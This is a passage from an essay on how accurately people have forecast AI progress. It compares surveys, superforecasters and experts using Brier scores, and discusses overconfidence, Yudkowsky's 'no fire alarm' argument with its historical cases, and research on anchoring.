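| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no system had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, a much smaller difference than the one by which the superforecasters did worse.

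Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

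So the experts' better results on AI may reflect a general habit of expecting more from technology, as well as knowledge of the field. Four AI questions are too few to show how much each contributed.

### One year ahead

The XPT forecasts covered three years in which AI changed a great deal. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited people to make forecasts for 2025 alone. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

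These respondents were very different from those in the ESPAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the date in the 2023 ESPAI was 2047. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. If enthusiasm for AI inflates forecasts, it should have inflated theirs.

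| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
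| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecasters had some help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model on five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher.

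Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench. Some of those who explained their answers thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Respondents' forecasts were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project had also forecast too high a score on that benchmark in AI 2027, its scenario of very fast progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records a forecast of 85% by mid-2025 and a best actual score of 74.5%.

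The least accurate forecast was for annualised revenue, which is the current rate of income scaled up to a full year. The true figure was nearly double the forecast, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in the year, and it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

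The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models, and three of these questions had a clear outcome. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 a respondent would have scored by answering 50% every time.

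Epoch AI then compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In XPT, too, accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views about risks over the rest of the century. So far, short-run accuracy has not helped identify whose long-run dates to believe.

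### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters' largest errors were about mathematics. Researchers in the 2016 ESPAI gave a median date of 2066 for AI that could prove new theorems good enough for top journals, and in the 2022 round the median was 2037. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked about a harder achievement, solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

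AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within two years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI released 706 further results in October.

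On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, expect people to remember 2026 "as the year in which mathematics changed".

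The 2024 median was therefore about 28 years too late, and the 2016 date for publishable theorems was about 40 years too late.

People much closer to the work were also surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its system on all six open Millennium problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. He may have thought success unlikely but not impossible. Still, people with access to the model did not expect a result that was one week away, so it's hard to see how outsiders could have predicted it years ahead.

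After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters on the LEAP panel put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%, according to Williams. The Riemann hypothesis was then proved, which gives their forecast a Brier score of (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

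Forecasts on an earlier LEAP question scored better. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert said 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter.

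The median expert's Brier score of 0.16 looks respectable, but it doesn't reflect errors in timing. The deadline was about fifteen years away, and AI solved the problem in one. Two experts who both gave 60% get the same score, even if one expected the solution in 2026 and the other in 2039. Most questions about AGI and superintelligence also have distant deadlines, so scores on them would miss the same kind of error.

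One person, Aidan McLau, expected progress too soon. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, and none did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86. The two questions differ, so the scores don't show which man is the better forecaster.

### Which groups came closest

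In October 2026, Todd scored his own forecasts alongside those of several groups. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI actually scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but progress still came more than three years earlier than he had predicted.

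The 421 AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 at least half a year before Todd joined LEAP. A self-selected group of mostly junior enthusiasts had given a much better forecast than a panel of experts chosen for their standing. The enthusiasts may have understood the pace of progress better, or they may just tend to give high forecasts, which were right that year.

AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, rose even faster. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

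Forecasts of AI's use in the economy were also too low, but by less. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's forecast was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

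Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. That standard is generous, since something could take three times as long as promised and still meet it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so his conclusion favors a position he already held. But he reports his own forecasting errors in detail, and the benchmark scores do not depend on his opinion.

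A forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) ran a more careful test on a small scale. In January 2026, the forecaster chose five kinds of activity and listed two tasks for each: an easier one that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one that they gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks.

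By mid-August, AI had clearly met two of the goals. Claude had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. AI could probably write a simple interactive novel, and it had proved enough new theorems to meet the hardest mathematics goal in spirit, although it might not have been able to write up the paper. AI looked likely to make a coherent four-minute film by December.

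That is somewhat ahead of schedule, and the forecaster estimated that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. According to the blog, the list was also biased towards tasks that are easy to specify. Those tasks are easier for AI too.

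### Forecasts that were too fast

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions about AI and checks them once their dates have passed. Most of the predictions for 2025 overestimated AI, which looks like the opposite of Todd's conclusion.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marks that forecast as "false in the relevant sense" for September 2025. She needs the qualification because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it, and she doesn't think counting lines is a sensible measure. Another commentator predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

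AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven forecasts on a website. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included the forecasts by Musk and Amodei, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The oldest was by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Fellows who answered Etzioni. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

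Musk has since moved his dates later. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By September 2026, Jin reported, his date was the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. His forecasts follow a version of Platt's law in which superintelligence stays one or two years away instead of 30.

The deadlines for other company leaders' forecasts have not yet passed. According to Wladawsky-Berger, these leaders forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

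Todd and Taylor disagree partly because they chose their forecasts differently. Taylor warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. The AI Forecast Ledger deliberately logs the "loudest" claims. LEAP and XPT put the same questions to every panelist, including people who would never have announced a forecast in public.

Forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress were mostly about test scores, mathematics and revenue, while those that overestimated it were mostly about AI replacing workers or exceeding human abilities in general. A model can pass an examination as soon as its developers finish training it. To replace an employee, it must also handle all the parts of the job that nobody thought to test, and an employer must trust it.

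### How much independent evidence there is

A long list of forecasts that were too slow is weaker evidence of bias than its length suggests. Progress in one family of models raises scores on many tests at once, so many of the entries are the same mistake counted several times.

The four AI outcomes in XPT show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. Forecasters with reasonable beliefs should not be that unlucky. But if the four outcomes always occur together, the superforecasters' probability for the combination could have been as high as their lowest single probability, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a poor forecast, but it could plausibly be bad luck. The true figure is somewhere in between, because language models drove the progress on all four.

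Different groups of forecasters also make the same mistakes. A handful of users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered the AI Digest questions separately. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows that they forecast revenue of $16.3 billion, compared with AI Digest's $16 billion, and a SWE-bench Verified score of 89.3%, compared with 88%. Their forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, but they added hardly any information on revenue and SWE-bench Verified, where the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

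Forecasts from an earlier period may have erred in the opposite direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It also reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters who now add a few years' worth of progress to every estimate would be correcting for errors from one period, and those errors may not continue.

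Survey writers also favour tests with clear answers, because they need outcomes they can measure, so their questions are not a random sample. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a computer can check a proof. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in those subjects while still struggling to plan a wedding. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench. The benchmark's problems give quick, clean feedback, so a high score does not mean that AI can do the messy work of real AI research.

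Superintelligence would have to surpass people in practically every field. A forecaster who was wrong by 28 years about a Millennium problem could therefore still be right about superintelligence, if the abilities AI lacks are ones nobody has measured. But a researcher who thought superintelligence was distant because AI was decades from solving such problems no longer has that reason.

XPT participants also answered a question closer to Etzioni's, estimating the probability that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, respectively, if he does, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he doesn't.

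## Overconfidence: forecast ranges that are too narrow

Most of the scored forecasts about AI benchmarks were too low. Forecasters can miss this way because their best guess was too low or because they trusted it too much, and people often confuse the two errors. Suppose someone predicts a score of 13% and AI then reaches 50%. The guess was poor, but if the forecaster had also said that any score up to 60% was possible, people relying on the forecast would have had some warning.

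A forecast is overconfident when its range is too narrow, regardless of where the range is centered. This differs from a directional error, in which the whole forecast is too early or too late (or, for a score, too low or too high). A forecaster corrects overconfidence by widening the range and a directional error by moving the forecast.

### How each error looks in the scores

Suppose four people forecast AI's scores on 20 benchmarks. For each benchmark, each person gives a median and a 90% range, which leaves a 5% chance of a score below the range and a 5% chance of one above it. The 20 results fall as follows.

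| Forecaster | Below the range | In the range, below the median | In the range, above the median | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Ada is well calibrated. Ben's ranges are as wide as hers, but 17 of the 20 results were above his medians, so he should raise his forecasts and keep his ranges the same width. Chloe's medians are as good as Ada's, with ten results on either side, but eight results fell outside her ranges instead of two. She needs ranges about twice as wide, not higher forecasts. Dev has Ben's low medians and Chloe's narrow ranges, and most of the results were above his ranges.

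Counting a forecaster's misses is not enough to show that the ranges are too narrow. Ben's ranges were as wide as Ada's, but he missed five times because they were in the wrong place. Diagnosing the problem also requires checking which side the misses fall on, and that takes many results.

### Trivia questions and political forecasts

Psychologists get many results quickly by asking about facts that can be looked up but that few people know exactly. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the classic study at Harvard in 1969 and published it in 1982. They asked students for 98% ranges for quantities such as American egg production and the number of doctors in the Boston Yellow Pages. Such ranges should miss the true value only 2% of the time, but 426 of 1,000 missed. Another group gave figures that they would find "astonishingly" low and high, and the true value fell outside those figures 38% of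 the time.

In 1992 Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker reported that business managers gave ranges that were too narrow, even on questions about their own industries. The managers' 90% ranges contained the right answer only about 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the group and the subject.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing experts' forecasts. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, collected more than 80,000 probabilities from them, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying much the same. As a group, the experts scored worse than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events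 they called certain did not happen. Experts who explained most of the world with one big idea were the most overconfident.

Tetlock chose political questions whose answers were in doubt, so the 15% figure does not apply to everything an AI researcher calls impossible. But his study shows that expertise and a professional reputation do not protect people from overconfidence.

### Ranges for AI

Forecasters can reveal overconfidence before the results are known. In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of AI models, asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). Readers answered half of the questions with a probability and half with a 90% range.

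Readers were asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, and each gave a range that they claimed to be 90% sure was right. Carlini reported in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025) that these ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at least half of them had to be wrong, whatever the result. For example, "20% to 45%" and "80% to 95%" cannot both be right. Readers could have given wider ranges, even "0% to 100%", which was certain to be right.

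A single question is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a 90% range allows for one miss in ten and this could be everyone's miss. But Carlini says the overconfidence was consistent across his questions. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. He preferred another answer, $2 billion to $20 trillion. On the programming question, some people set their upper limit below 50%, though OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat that in some contests when they answered.

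Carlini's readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and they may have found a range of 0% to 100% too dull to submit. But he found the same overconfidence in people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in people who thought language models would never be useful, so this kind of overconfidence does not bias forecasts towards early or late dates.

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Sixty to seventy people on the forecasting site Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark, awarded for accuracy. For each forecast, they assigned probabilities across the range of possible scores.

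| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the ranges had been the right width and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. In both misses, the result was above the range and the question involved language models, so the forecasters probably had the same problem as Dev, with medians that were too low and ranges that were too narrow.

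The MATH result came from the model Minerva, whose developers published it on the day of the deadline. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Nobody in 2021 could have known which day the result would be published, but a sensible range had to include both 7% and 50%.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains some of the error. Eli Lifland, who forecast the same questions, thought that a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that he would still have given a MATH score that high less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that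 score in 2022.

Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares forecasts made in the summer of 2022 with the best scores in June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts this time, and the results fell near the middle of them, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Metaculus users did slightly better. On Hypermind, the MATH result was inside the forecasters' range, but the MMLU result was again far outside. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%.

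Two results are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated. If the results were independent, ranges that deserved only 50% confidence would contain both a quarter of the time. Steinhardt still became more optimistic about experts, because those who made formal forecasts for money in 2022 did much better than those he had talked to in hallways the year before.

Steinhardt also compared his MATH forecast for 2024 with that of the AI experts in XPT. Their medians were almost the same, at 80.7% and 80%, but his range extended higher. He gave a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%, and the experts gave a 5% chance of one above 95%. A year later, Metaculus users put the chance of a score above 97.5% at about 7%, and of one above 95% at about 15%. This suggests that the experts' median was about right but that they were probably too sure the score would stay below 95%. Steinhardt attributes this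 overconfidence to their having had less practice.

The 2016 round of ESPAI is evidence against overconfidence, because Alexander found that only one of the researchers' 90% ranges had failed, the one on Angry Birds. People as overconfident as the Harvard students would have failed several times. But many of the milestones were not due yet, and each range combined the answers of many people. When hundreds of people disagree, their combined forecast can be wide enough even if most of them gave narrow ranges. The pooled answers of Carlini's readers would likewise have covered most of the possible results.

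Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked a set of models for 90% ranges on 1,000 real-world numerical questions. No model's ranges contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time, and the ranges missed more often on questions about larger quantities.

### Yudkowsky's argument from confident denials

A better-known argument that AI experts are overconfident uses historical examples instead of scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI publicised in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. He cited three leading experts who misjudged their own fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford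 dismissed the idea of getting net energy from the atom as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky thinks an expert who says "fifty years" is mostly reporting the feeling of not seeing how to make the breakthrough. Experts have this feeling when the breakthrough is fifty years away and may still have it when it is two years away. Most experts are also outside the leading project, so they judge the difficulty from what they know themselves, while the date of the breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. They also judge it by how hard the work is with this year's tools, although better tools may let a graduate student do the same work in a week a few years later.

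Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Yudkowsky's point was that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out much smaller achievements for two years.

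The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people look to one another before they show alarm, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no event to do the same for AGI, because people could always dispute the signs.

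Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she strongly agreed with about half of this. Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react but, having collected examples of people ignoring real alarms, doubts that they are waiting for one. She expects evidence to accumulate and opinion to change gradually until AGI arrives, as happens with other dangers. The large shift in survey dates after 2022 fits her account better than one in which experts stay calm until the end. But Yudkowsky could cite September 2026, when OpenAI's own researchers did not expect, a week beforehand, that their system would solve a Millennium problem.

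### What Rutherford and Fermi said

The three stories are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they sound. Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933, and two days later New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a more careful sentence, in which Rutherford was speaking of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

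Rutherford's statement was correct about those means. His colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters spent roughly six million times as much energy as they got back. Within a day of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a reaction set off by neutrons that would release more neutrons and so keep itself going, which would not require better aim.

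Rutherford may also have been less sceptical than his famous wrong forecast suggested. Around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that research on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence, and in a 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened up "new possibilities". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, cites the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect.

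Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely, not impossible. According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that there was a "remote possibility", which he put at ten per cent when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange, including Rabi's reply that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky's "90% confidence that it was impossible" expresses the same estimate but sounds much more like a denial.

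Fermi's 10% was also a reasonable forecast. Physicists knew by then that uranium could split, but according to a history by the American Institute of Physics, this did not mean that a chain reaction would follow. Nobody had yet established whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain one. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts will score just as badly.

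Wright's forecast of fifty years was closer to a real blunder, but we know about it because he recounted it at his own expense in a 1908 speech, when it made a good story.

### Denials that proved right

All three forecasts are famous because they soon turned out to be wrong. Nobody keeps a list of the scientists who correctly said that something was decades away, so we can't tell from these stories how often such forecasts are wrong.

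Badash and colleagues collected four decades of opinion about atomic energy, which gives some idea of what a fuller list would contain. The chemist Frederick Soddy had been talking of enormous stores of atomic energy since 1903. In 1914 Rutherford said that releasing the atom's energy at will did not look at all promising, and the first chain reaction came 28 years later. In January 1933 an interview with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". The sceptics were right for most of this period, but wrong just before the breakthrough. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. Less than three years later, chemists in Berlin split uranium.

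Some optimistic AI forecasts have also failed and been forgotten. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant. His company did not have one by that date.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He claims only that experts issue the same denials whether a breakthrough is near or far, so a denial is no evidence about the date, and not that a breakthrough follows every denial. But three examples can't establish how often experts issue denials in each case. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough within five years, and that experts always deny it when it is further away. If they also deny it every time it is near, their denial leaves the chance at 10%. If they deny it half the time when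 it is near, the chance falls to about 5%, and if they do so one time in twenty, it falls to about 0.6%. The stories of Wright and Bohr show that experts sometimes deny what is near, but not whether they do so nearly always or one time in twenty.

Tetlock's study is better evidence for the same conclusion, because he recorded the forecasts in advance and counted successes as well as failures. No one has done this on a similar scale for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

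### "Never" and "0%"

A quarter of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey said that superintelligence would never arrive. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median estimate of the chance of full automation of labour within ten years was 0%. Some of these respondents surely rounded a very small chance down to zero. But nobody can know that either answer is literally true just because they can't see how to build such a system.

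The Brier score adds only a small penalty for this. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores 1 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. Some forecasters prefer the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that rule, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, one of 0.01% scores 9.2, and one of 0% scores infinity.

The infinite penalty has a practical justification. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance, and then sees evidence that is 100 times likelier if it is coming than if it isn't, should move to about 50%. Someone who gives it a 0% chance should stay there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Real people would presumably change their minds, which suggests that the probability they actually held was above zero.

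Checking very small probabilities also takes a longer track record than anyone has. Twenty or 30 resolved questions about AI are too few to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right to say "one in a thousand" from one whose "one in a thousand" events happen one time in fifty.

"Never" can be a sound answer when a well-tested law rules a technology out, as with perpetual motion machines, but people can be wrong about what the laws rule out. The physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, was convinced that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage" with atomic energy. His evidence was that the elements that release energy when they break apart make up less than 1% of all matter. As Badash and colleagues point out, 1% of the Earth's crust is still a great deal of material, and Millikan had ignored fusion. Unlike Rutherford, he had not limited his claim to the means available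 at the time. Dafoe and Russell drew the same lesson for AI, writing that it may be unwise to say a powerful technology will never be developed.

Correcting for overconfidence means widening a forecast range at both ends, so it is not a reason to expect superintelligence soon. A researcher who is sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2060 should give more weight to the 2030s and also to the next century. A forecast with an early median can also have a wide range. When Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the forecasts behind AI 2027 with a new model, each put more than 100 years between the dates by which he gave superintelligence a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving.

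## Anchoring: forecasts that stay near a starting number

Widening a range helps little if the range is in the wrong place, and where people put it can depend on a number they happened to see. Psychologists call this anchoring. On the usual account, a person starts from the number and adjusts away from it, but stops too soon, at the first answer that seems plausible. Someone who finds any date from 2030 to 2080 plausible for superintelligence would say about 2080 after reading a headline about 2100, and about 2030 after reading one about 2027. If this account is right, anchoring should be strongest on questions people know least about, such as the date of superintelligence.

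### A wheel, a house and a pair of dice

In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among people whose wheel stopped at 65. The starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

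People can also supply the anchor themselves. In the same article, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Their median estimates were 2,250 and 512 respectively, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but not far enough.

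Professionals also anchor when they make judgments in their own field. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Arizona inspect a house and read a packet of information that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The gap between the average valuations was about 41% of the gap between the asking prices. Few agents mentioned the asking price when they explained their valuations.

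The agents had some reason to use the asking price, since it contains some information, but anchoring also occurs with numbers that contain none. In a German experiment that Birte Englich and colleagues published in 2006, legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. They said whether the sentence should be more or less than that number of months, then chose its length. The average was 5.3 months among those who rolled a 3 and 7.8 months among those who rolled a 9.

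### How well the finding has held up

Many famous results in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments, but anchoring has been unusually reliable. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* repeated a set of well-known experiments, including four anchoring questions, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four questions produced larger effects than the original study.

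That original study, by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995, also included a group that saw no anchor. This group's median estimate of the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among people who had first considered whether the river was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 among people who had first considered 2,000 miles. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made the answers more accurate. An anchor makes an estimate less accurate only if it is further from the truth than the person's own guess would have been.

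The evidence that anchors affect what people will pay is weaker. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins gathers attempts to repeat a study in which arbitrary numbers had changed the prices people offered for ordinary goods. One attempt found a smaller effect, and a field experiment with peanuts and collectible sports cards found none. Perhaps this is because people already have a reasonable idea of what peanuts are worth to them. They have less to go on when forecasting AGI, which is more like guessing the length of a river.

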